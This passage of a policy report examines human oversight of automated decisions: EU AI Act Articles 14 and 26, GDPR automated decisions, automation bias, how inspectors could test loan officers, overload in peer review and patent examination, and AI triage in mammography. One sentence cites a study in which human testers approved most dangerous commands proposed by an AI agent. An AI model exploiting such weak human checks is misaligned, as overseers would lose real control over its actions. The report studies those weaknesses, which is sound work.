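The rule's practical effect is uncertain because Privacy International gives no figure for how often officials accept IPIC's recommendations. It infers the pressure to accept them from the tool's design and from officials' backlogs and targets. It also points out that the Home Office has listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Officials can notice such a mistake only by checking the person's file, and IPIC's rules require those who find one to write an explanation.

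## Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates both the company that develops an AI system, which it calls the provider, and the organisation that uses the system, which it calls the deployer. Their strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for sorting job applications, marking exams and scoring people for credit. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

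A company can't escape these duties by adding a human reviewer, because under the Commission's draft guidance a high-risk system stays in that category even if a person takes part in the decision (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). Providers may exempt some systems on their own assessment, such as those not meant to influence a completed human decision without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that Article 14 would then not apply, even though people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. Credit scoring normally stays within the rules because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

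### Duties of providers and deployers

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text as amended to 27 July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

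Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. In the examples, a hypothetical loan officer works with a credit score.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that the score is less reliable for self-employed people, and notices when refusals suddenly rise |
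| Remain aware of automation bias | Knows that people tend to accept a score without questioning it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 620 is a probability, a rank or something else |
| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | Approves an applicant whom the system would refuse |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halts scoring when the system reads incomes wrongly |

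An officer can have all five abilities that Article 14 describes without using any of them. For example, an officer who accepts every recommendation after two seconds may still understand the score and be able to override the recommendation. Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each output. Depending on the system, a deployer could comply through monitoring instead.

Article 14 has a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a list of names. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, the pair catches 84%, because a false match gets through only when both miss it. The gain is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes, and disappears if the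 second person copies the first. The rule also doubles the review work. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are some of the most likely uses of the technology.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters in cases like that of the Polish job-centre clerks, who could change a score but reportedly feared their supervisors' reaction. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system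 helps make decisions about them.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum review time per item, a limit on volume or a required detection rate, and neither explicitly requires anyone to measure how many faults the reviewers catch. The deployer therefore chooses how many items need review and how long each one gets. A regulator could argue that the "necessary support" required by Article 26 includes enough time. But Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, so a deployer with too few reviewers would have a counterargument.

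The provider could fill this gap. If its instructions allowed each officer no more than 40 reviews a day, the deployer would have to comply. But a system that needs many reviewers is harder to sell, so providers have a reason not to set such a limit.

### Delayed dates and unfinished standards

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to any system. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The new dates, which also cover Article 26, are:

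| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid Article 14 for as long as it keeps the system. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

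The Omnibus gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

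The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in the version issued by Germany's standards institute, DIN, has human oversight clauses on reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias and the independence of people who review biometric matches. DIN published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. The overload clause could be very useful if it required providers to state how many cases one person can handle, but much less useful if it only required them to consider the problem.

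There is a dispute over who writes such clauses. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026). Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry interests may capture standard-setting. Companies that sell or use AI systems would save money if a standard required little review.

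The Commission also has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. In May it published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), but these mainly help companies work out whether a system is high-risk. They were due in February, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported no date for a final version. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a practical guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

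### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

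Adding a person who signs everything does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated, according to guidelines revised in 2018 by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European data protection regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. This describes review well, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a person made a particular decision.

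In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A person who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had reached their score. SCHUFA explained its general method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

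The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, applicants would have had a gap in protection, because the lender usually couldn't explain the score and the agency could have denied making a decision.

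Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. This is because Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do, while the SCHUFA ruling concerns how far the score determines the result. They think SCHUFA's own scoring probably falls outside the AI Act because it does not meet the Act's definition of AI.

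The ruling leaves open the difficult case of a loan officer who reads every file carefully but agrees with the score 99% of the time because the score is so good. The outcome almost always follows the score, as it did with SCHUFA's customers, yet the review is real. The regulators' 2018 criteria are more helpful here, because they suggest that an officer who sees information the score leaves out, has time to consider it and can point to cases where it changed the result is probably making a real decision.

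### How the mandate could become a formality

Many governments had adopted oversight rules before the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) mentions Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, whose requirements are similar to the Act's but less specific. The examples come from Ben Green, whose 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made entirely by machine, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required meaningful human input.

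Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what human oversight policies ask of them. Green also argues that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable, since an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the agency adopts the system.

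The evidence strongly supports Green's claim about ability when people approve items in bulk. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, and the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. But Yan's participants, who saw plainly worded requests without a long run of harmless ones, refused about 60% of the actions that went too far. People's ability therefore depends a good deal on the conditions, which a law could regulate. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows which algorithms governments would have rejected if they couldn't have promised human oversight.

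In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator may be blamed when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft. Accounts that concentrated on the pilots' errors understated how automation had left them unprepared to take over.

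A loan officer who signs 200 applications a day is in a similar position. If the system turns out to have refused good applicants, the lender can produce the officer's signature on every refusal. The AI Act offers the officer some protection because its duties and fines fall on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. But it does not stop the lender from disciplining or publicly blaming the officer.

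Laux and Ruschemeier concentrate on the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. They know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias, and the drafting history doesn't explain why the Act names only this one. The Act expressly places the duty on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But workload, task complexity, tiredness and training also contribute to the bias, and the deployer controls most of those. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers probably share the duty, because their staff could hardly have the "necessary" training without knowing about the bias. However, Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

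They see a considerable risk that providers will treat giving notice as enough to meet the duty. A lender's software might show a message each morning warning officers not to rely too heavily on the score. This would make the officers aware of the problem but give them no more time or information. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed 61% of the silent defects, even though they had read plain instructions that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality.

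A provider could also include too many warnings. If the software constantly warned that its scores might be wrong, officers might reject correct ones, which would harm the lender and its applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk deliberately, because a person who wrongly overrides a machine has at least kept control of the decision.

### An experiment in hiring and lending

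The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested human oversight with the kind of professionals who would carry it out under the Act. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions using recommendations from an AI system. Some used a generic system whose recommendations were discriminatory, and others used one programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with some of the participants, with experts on fair AI and with policymakers.

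Participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the generic system from discriminating. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study concluded that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

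A simple model shows how both results can arise. Suppose reviewers follow the system in a share f of cases and otherwise use their own judgement. Let g be the gap between the system's approval rates for equally qualified men and women, and h the gap when reviewers decide for themselves. The gap in the final decisions is then

f × g + (1 − f) × h

In an invented example, reviewers follow the system 80% of the time, the system's fairness gap is 10 percentage points, and the reviewers' own gap is 5, so the final gap is 9 points. With the same reviewers and a system that has no gap, the final gap falls to 1 point. This suggests that when reviewers usually follow the system, improving it can do much more for fairness than adding a reviewer.

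More time for each application might not have helped much, because discrimination is hard to see in a single file. An officer who sees one woman refused with a plausible score can't tell whether a man with the same finances would have been accepted. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider says that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. If an employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and fails the test, but interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. Finding a reliable pattern requires looking at many decisions together, which an officer approving files one by one is badly placed to do.

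No real applicant lost a job or a loan in the experiment. The people overseeing the AI also said they lacked guidance on overriding it, which Articles 14 and 26 may require companies to provide. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding a professional to the process isn't enough, but weaker evidence about how oversight would work if the Act were strictly enforced.

### Effectiveness, appeals and measurement

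The Act's wording supports a reply to these critics. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", so a company that merely collects signatures is breaking the law. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that the duty of awareness would be meaningless unless someone assessed whether the measures worked, and that signs of automation bias could be evidence of a breach. For a large company, fines for breaching either article can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

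This is a good legal argument, but the regulator still has to prove its case. One wrong decision proves little, because careful people also make mistakes, and in many cases nobody knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to rely on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions and records, such as time stamps that show how quickly people approved decisions. The argument is also weaker when a provider supplies an excellent interface to a deployer that gives its staff ten seconds per case. Oversight then fails because of the deployer's staffing, and the regulator has to rely on the vaguer duty of "necessary support".

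Oversight can be worthwhile even if reviewers miss most errors. An applicant who is refused a loan may want to put their case to a person who can change the decision, and a court may need to know who was responsible. Reviewing only contested decisions also takes much less capacity than reviewing all of them. If a lender refuses 600 people a day and 5% of them object, officers have 30 cases to reconsider. At 40 minutes each, that is 20 hours of work, which four officers could do in five hours each.

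Appeals find only some of the errors. The other 570 people get no second review, and they may be the ones who don't know they can appeal or have less time to do so. Appeals also miss loans that were wrongly approved, because the people who receive them don't object. An appeal helps only if the person who hears it is free to disagree with the system. At Cigna, a second doctor upheld the refusal to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test, and only an outside reviewer reversed it. Appeals are therefore a reason to keep people in the process, but they do not justify having an officer sign all 2,000 decisions.

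Standards could supply the measurements that the Act lacks. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty becomes stricter as researchers learn more. They consider testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper but easier to satisfy on paper, since a company can tick a box for training without knowing whether the training helped.

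Measurement is also easier for some systems than others. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human oversight in policing relies on assumptions that hold for AI built for one task but not for general-purpose models. A face match is either right or wrong, but a summary of a witness statement can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true, and two competent officers may disagree about whether it does. Testers can plant a false name in a summary and count how many reviewers notice, but they learn little from this about whether reviewers would notice a misleading omission. Credit scoring is easier to inspect because reviewers can check much of the information behind a score.

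### Inspecting a lender with 2,000 applications a day

The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include credit scoring that can deny people a loan. Suppose a lender's system scores 2,000 applications a day and recommends whether to approve each one. Ten loan officers sign the decisions, and each has six hours a day for this work. An inspector wants to know whether the officers are reviewing the applications.

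The inspector could start with staffing. To estimate how long a proper review takes, experienced officers could work through a sample of files without a time limit. If they average ten minutes per file, a day's applications would take 333 hours to review. The lender's ten officers have 60 hours a day between them, enough for 18% of the applications, so they cannot be reviewing all of them properly. Full coverage would take 56 officers. The inspector needs only the rota, the number of applications and a small trial to make this calculation.

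If most applications are easy, the lender could send officers only the 300 closest to the cut-off score, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. In the remaining ten hours, they could review 60 of the other 1,700, chosen at random. The lender would then have to admit that it decides most of those 1,700 automatically, which would describe the process more accurately than ten officers' signatures on all 2,000 decisions. Under the GDPR, it would need a legal ground for the automatic decisions and would have to offer the required safeguards.

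The officers' 60 hours allow an average of 1.8 minutes per application, but they might spend 1.8 minutes on every application, or ten minutes on each of 200 difficult cases and 53 seconds on each of the rest. The inspector should therefore ask for the time spent on each case and a record of which documents the officer opened. The automatic logs that Article 26 requires may not contain this information, since they record what the AI system did. The lender's own case-management software is a more likely source. Six months of records would cover about 250,000 applications, enough to see whether officers speed up late in the day or when the queue is long.

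An inspector learns more from overrides by separating them by type of case. The table shows one day at two imaginary lenders, each with an override rate of 3%.

| Score | Applications | Overrides at lender A | Overrides at lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the cut-off | 1,200 | 6 (0.5%) | 36 (3%) |
| Close to the cut-off | 300 | 45 (15%) | 9 (3%) |
| Well below the cut-off | 500 | 9 (1.8%) | 15 (3%) |
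| All | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | 60 (3%) |

Lender A's officers mostly disagree with the system where a little extra information could change the result. Lender B's overrides are spread evenly, as they would be if officers picked cases at random to look conscientious. The pattern at lender A is encouraging but does not prove that its officers are right. They could be using the close cases to favour applicants they like, so the inspector should also compare how often overrides help or hurt men, women and other groups. The inspector can use repayment records to check loans that officers granted against the system's advice, but not to find out whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

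The inspector could measure detection directly by seeding errors. Over 20 working days, the inspector could have the lender add 200 fictitious applications, each with a known fault, to the 40,000 real ones. A fault might be an income with an extra zero or a debt belonging to someone with a similar name. The software would cancel the resulting decisions before they took effect. If officers caught 120 of the 200, their detection rate would be 60%, give or take seven percentage points. With only 20 planted faults, the margin would be about 21 points, too wide to be much use. The test should also include fictitious applications without faults, to measure false alarms.

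The planted files should go through the whole process, not only into the set of cases that officers normally see. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 real applications contain a fault, and 20 of those 40 are among the 300 applications close to the cut-off. If officers review only the 300 and catch 60% of the faulty applications there, they catch 12 of the 40, or 30%.

The inspector needs a different test for discrimination, because it may not be visible in any one file. The inspector could create pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and sex, attach a recommendation to refuse the woman and approve the man, and send them to different officers. If the officers follow the recommendations, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment tended to, the lender's human oversight is not correcting this kind of bias. With 100 pairs, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points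 between the approval rates could be due to chance, and 400 pairs would halve that margin.

Neither article sets a minimum detection rate. The inspector could instead test whether the officers have enough time, by giving the same officers a second set of files with planted faults and ten minutes for each file. If their detection rate rises from 30% to 70%, lack of time explains more than half of the faults they missed, and the inspector has a strong argument that the lender isn't giving them the "necessary support". If the rate hardly rises, hiring 46 more officers would achieve little, and the lender would do better to change what the officers see on the screen or fix the scoring system.

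## Peer review and patent examination under rising submissions

The lender in the last example could reduce its officers' work by sending them fewer files and letting software decide the rest. A scientific journal or patent office cannot do this as easily, because anyone may submit and every submission is meant to be judged by a qualified person. In peer review, other researchers read a paper and advise a journal or conference whether to accept it. In patent examination, an official searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and decides whether the invention is new and inventive enough for a patent.

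Peer reviewers and patent examiners do not control V, the number of items submitted. Naito contrasts them with a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis and controls its own caseload. The effort of writing a paper or a patent application used to limit submissions, but language models have removed much of that effort. A person still has to read each submission, except in fields where software can check correctness.

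### How fast submissions are growing

Kusumegi and colleagues studied more than two million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) for a 2025 article in *Science*. Their widely quoted estimate is that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Naito, who cites the article, points out that these are one-time increases among adopters, not yearly growth in all submissions. If half of all authors adopted the tools and each then wrote 50% more, total output would rise by 25% and then level off. Naito considers growth of 10% to 27% a year plausible while adoption spreads, but not established.

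Submissions to arXiv, a large preprint server, have recently grown faster than Kusumegi and colleagues' figures can explain. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Submissions grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. Even if every author had adopted AI since 2024 and increased their output by the full 89.3%, submissions would have risen by less than the 96% that arXiv recorded. Either more people are submitting or newer tools have a larger effect. The arXiv counts measure the load on its volunteer moderators, who screen papers for suitability, not the load on peer reviewers.

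The evidence from patents is more mixed. The Japan Patent Office (JPO) received 82,188 applications in December 2025, up from 30,507 in November, according to its *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). The Japanese trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But applications fell back to 20,776 in January, and the total for the first three months of 2026 was within 0.3% of the total for the same months of 2025, according to later JPO figures.

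The surge also added little to examiners' work at first. Japan examines an application only if someone requests it within three years of filing and pays 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim (each claim defines something the patent would protect). There were 19,914 requests in December, only 6.2% more than a year earlier. Some of the extra work may come later. Applicants filed about 51,600 more applications in December than in the previous December, and requests normally number about three quarters of filings. At that ratio, examiners would receive some 38,000 extra cases, which would add about 6% a year to their work if spread over three years.

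US patent applications fell by 9% in 2025 to their lowest level since 2019, according to IFI CLAIMS's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). US applications usually become public 18 months after filing, so a count of published applications would mostly reflect filing decisions made before 2025. Still, easier drafting hasn't caused a surge in applications at every office that accepts them from anyone.

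### Peer reviews written by AI

Peer reviewers can use AI to write, as authors can. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, publishes its reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran AI detectors on about 19,000 papers and more than 70,000 reviews for the 2026 conference. They classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half. By contrast, 9% of the papers had more than 50% AI text.

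Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector. To check it, Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of the 21%. Whether the reviewers read the papers is less clear, because the detector analyzes only the wording. A reviewer may have studied the paper, noted several objections and had a model write them up.

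Emi thinks many reviewers delegated their judgement to AI as well as the writing, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Emi argues that average scores should have been the same if reviewers had used AI only to phrase their own opinions. This is suggestive, but reviewers who turn to AI may already have been more lenient or more hurried.

Each paper had about four reviews. If the AI-written reviews were spread randomly across papers, 61% of papers would have had at least one, but only about 0.2% would have had only AI-written reviews. Almost every paper would have had some human judgement, though often from fewer people than the conference intended.

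Separate evidence indicates that peer reviewers miss faults they could easily check. Naito cites a 2026 study by Russinovich and colleagues of papers accepted in 2025 at the AI conference NeurIPS and the computer security conference USENIX Security. About one in twenty contained at least two references that AI models had probably invented. A reviewer can expose an invented reference by looking it up. The study counted only accepted papers, not those that reviewers had stopped, so the figure doesn't measure how often reviewers catch invented references. Many reviewers have also never regarded checking references as their job.

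### US patent examiners with fewer hours

The US patent office sets how many hours its examiners get for each application, so researchers can study what examiners do with less time. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. The office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion cuts the hours allotted to an application by about 10% to 15%. Four to seven promotions at that rate would halve them. In an immunotherapy example from Patent Progress (2018), a policy blog, a less experienced examiner has 15.74 hours for each office action (a written decision on an application) and a senior examiner has 12.12.

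After promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were weaker than average. Frakes and Wasserman had expected examiners who lacked time to search less for prior art. Without that search, an examiner can't easily reject an invention as obvious, because the rejection must cite earlier documents from which a skilled person could have arrived at the invention.

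Comparing junior with senior examiners could not by itself show that the hours caused the difference in grant rates. Written Description (2014), a blog about patent research, notes that Lemley and Sampat had already found that experienced examiners grant more patents. This could happen because strict examiners leave. If one examiner grants 50% of applications and another 70%, the average rises from 60% to 70% when the first one quits, even though neither has changed their behaviour. Following the same examiners through their careers rules out this explanation.

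Examiners' allotted hours drop at each promotion, while experience, which might also make them more generous, builds up gradually. A change in behaviour at promotion therefore suggests that the drop in hours caused it. It is harder to rule out other things that change with a promotion, such as how closely examiners are supervised. In a 2017 comment to the patent office, Frakes and Wasserman called their evidence of causation "suggestive".

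The result does not mean that every overloaded reviewer becomes more lenient. A US examiner has to justify a rejection, so a shortage of time favours granting, much as the Home Office's rule favours accepting IPIC's recommendations. A hurried peer reviewer can reject a paper as easily as accept it. The examiners also had hours for each case, compared with 1.2 seconds for Cigna's doctors, and had no AI-drafted applications to deal with. Their decisions still changed as their time shrank.

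### Compound growth against linear hiring

Naito asks how long an institution can keep up with rising submissions by hiring. Suppose that its review load, W, grows by the same percentage every year, while its capacity, C, grows by the same amount every year:

W(t) = W₀ × (1 + g)^t

C(t) = C₀ × (1 + a × t)

Here t is the number of years, g is the growth rate of the load, and a is the capacity added each year as a share of the original capacity. W₀ and C₀ are the starting values. Their ratio, s = C₀/W₀, is the initial slack, so s = 2 means that the institution starts with twice the capacity it needs. Load catches up with capacity when (1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t), or, after taking logarithms, when

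t × ln(1 + g) = ln(s) + ln(1 + a × t)

The left side rises linearly while the right side rises ever more slowly, so the left eventually overtakes the right, however large s and a are. Naito's theorem is that load growing at a compound rate exceeds linearly growing capacity after a finite time.

If the institution hires nobody, a is zero, the last term disappears and

t = ln(s)/ln(1 + g)

With 30% annual growth, an office that starts with twice the capacity it needs reaches its limit in ln(2)/ln(1.3) = 0.693/0.262 = 2.6 years. Doubling capacity adds another 2.6 years, regardless of the initial slack, because it adds ln(2) to the numerator. A permanent 95% cut in the load adds 11.4 years.

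Limiting submissions works differently because it reduces g, which is in the denominator. The table compares measures for an office that starts with s = 2 and 30% growth.

| Measure | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| Add 10% of the original staff every year | 3.9 |
| Double the staff at once | 5.3 |
| Add as many people as the original staff every year | 12.6 |
| Halve the growth rate to 15% | 5.0 |
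| Stop growth in submissions, but each takes 10% longer to review every year | 7.3 |
| Stop growth in submissions, and review time per item stays the same | Never |

A limit that stops growth in submissions can therefore prevent overload indefinitely, which linear hiring cannot do. But a limit that only slows growth is not always better than hiring. In this example, doubling the staff delays overload slightly longer than halving the growth rate does, but with s = 4, overload comes after 9.9 years if growth is halved and after 7.9 if the staff is doubled. An office already close to overload may benefit more from new reviewers at first.

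### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem depends on capacity growing linearly. If capacity also compounds, at a rate h, load overtakes it only if load's growth rate g is greater than h. With s = 2, load overtakes capacity after 8.7 years if load grows 30% a year and capacity 20%, but never does if both grow 30%. Few institutions could expand their staff by 30% a year indefinitely, but AI tools that improve every year might increase each reviewer's capacity at that pace.

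Naito assumes that AI assistance multiplies review capacity by some limited factor, and argues that a person who is accountable for a decision still has to verify the AI's checks. The assumption may prove wrong, but the argument matters more, because AI can increase the number of finished reviews without increasing the amount of reviewing. A reviewer who submits four AI-written reports in the time one used to take, without reading any of the papers, has quadrupled their output but not increased review capacity.

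Compound growth may not last. Japan's surge was over in a month. But mathematics submissions to arXiv were 33.5% higher in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, so 30% growth is realistic in some fields for now.

A limit per person also doesn't cap total submissions, because the number of people submitting can grow. If 30,000 people each submitted two papers a month, arXiv would receive 60,000 a month, 50% more than in September 2026. In Naito's simulations, a limit keeps total volume to no more than twice its starting level, but an institution open to anyone can't guarantee the same result.

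People may also put more into each submission. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. If a limit on papers leads authors to combine three short papers into one long one, the number of submissions (V) falls but the time needed for each one (L) rises.

Naito therefore proposes adding two controls to the limit. An institution would cap the hours its reviewers spend on submissions and score each submission by countable features, such as its length and number of claims. Anyone exceeding the normal limits would have to give up time. In one version, they would wait in an office that checks their identity. The wait would be two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a submission scoring eight times the threshold would require 16 hours.

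Naito doesn't recommend this version. It would be hardest on people with disabilities, people who live far away and people in poor countries, and wealthy applicants could hire others to wait for them. Naito uses it to show that an institution could ration review without first judging each submission's content.

In 100,000 simulations with randomly chosen parameters, load first exceeded capacity in a median of five years with hiring alone and eight years with the full proposal. The parameter ranges are assumptions, and there is no direct evidence of how fast L is growing. If applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, the proposal outlasted hiring alone in fewer than half the simulations. Even when the proposal worked, the institution would typically have had to delay or refuse half of all demand by the tenth year.

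### Limits, bans and fees in 2026

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris describes this as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and reports that September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, roughly two for every nine papers. 闻乐 (2026) explains in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that a rejected paper still counts toward the limit because moderators have spent time on it. A rule from 2024 also limits each person to three active submissions at a time.

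The limit rarely affects most researchers, but it often affects the most prolific. Someone who finishes a paper every two months on average, at random intervals, would have three or more ready in only about 1.4% of months, but someone who averages two a month would in about a third of them. Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of published science now depends on how much time moderators have. Researchers whose AI tools and automated laboratories really do produce results faster must wait along with people who submit filler. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person submitting, so large teams can avoid it more easily by having co-authors take turns.

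arXiv has also tried to keep out material that is expensive to moderate. Since October 2025 it has required review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first, a rule that The Decoder says it may extend to other fields. This moves some of the load onto journals and conferences, whose reviewers are also short of time. arXiv now also requires an English version of every paper, partly because moderators can't judge papers in languages they don't read, as Physics Today reports.

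According to AlternativeTo, arXiv introduced one-year bans in May 2026 for authors who submit unchecked AI content, such as invented references. The bans give authors a reason to check their papers themselves, which would reduce L for later readers, but they deter authors only to the extent that someone notices the faults.

Conferences have relied more on penalties and detectors than on limits. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the output. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a reviewer who submits false claims or invented references may have their own papers rejected without review. The threat is strong because many reviewers are also authors, but senior reviewers have to spend time deciding which reports warrant the penalty.

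NeurIPS ran Pangram's detector on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The detector flagged AI writing in every section of 273 of them (28%). The organisers found this surprisingly high, since the same detector had flagged only 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026. Although a detector can screen thousands of papers with little effort, it can't distinguish a careful argument written with AI help from one that nobody thought about.

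Patent offices generally do not limit how many applications a person may file. The US office came close in 2007, when it adopted a rule restricting the number of claims in each application, but it withdrew the rule in 2009 after a court challenge. According to JPO (2026), Japan's office kept to its target of deciding applications within 14 months on average, and Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* found no major change in how long applicants waited for a first response. The main test of the office's capacity will come by the end of 2028, the deadline for applicants from December 2025 to decide whether to pay the examination fee.

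## AI triage in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening is also short of qualified readers, but its workload is known in advance. Screening programmes invite women of certain ages at set intervals, so making mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) easier to produce doesn't increase their number. Researchers in Sweden tested whether an AI system could decide which mammograms needed a second human reader, then followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

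### Double reading and the shortage of radiologists

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. If a finding is hard to judge, they can discuss it at a consensus meeting before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, a programme would need almost 2,300 second readings to find one more cancer.

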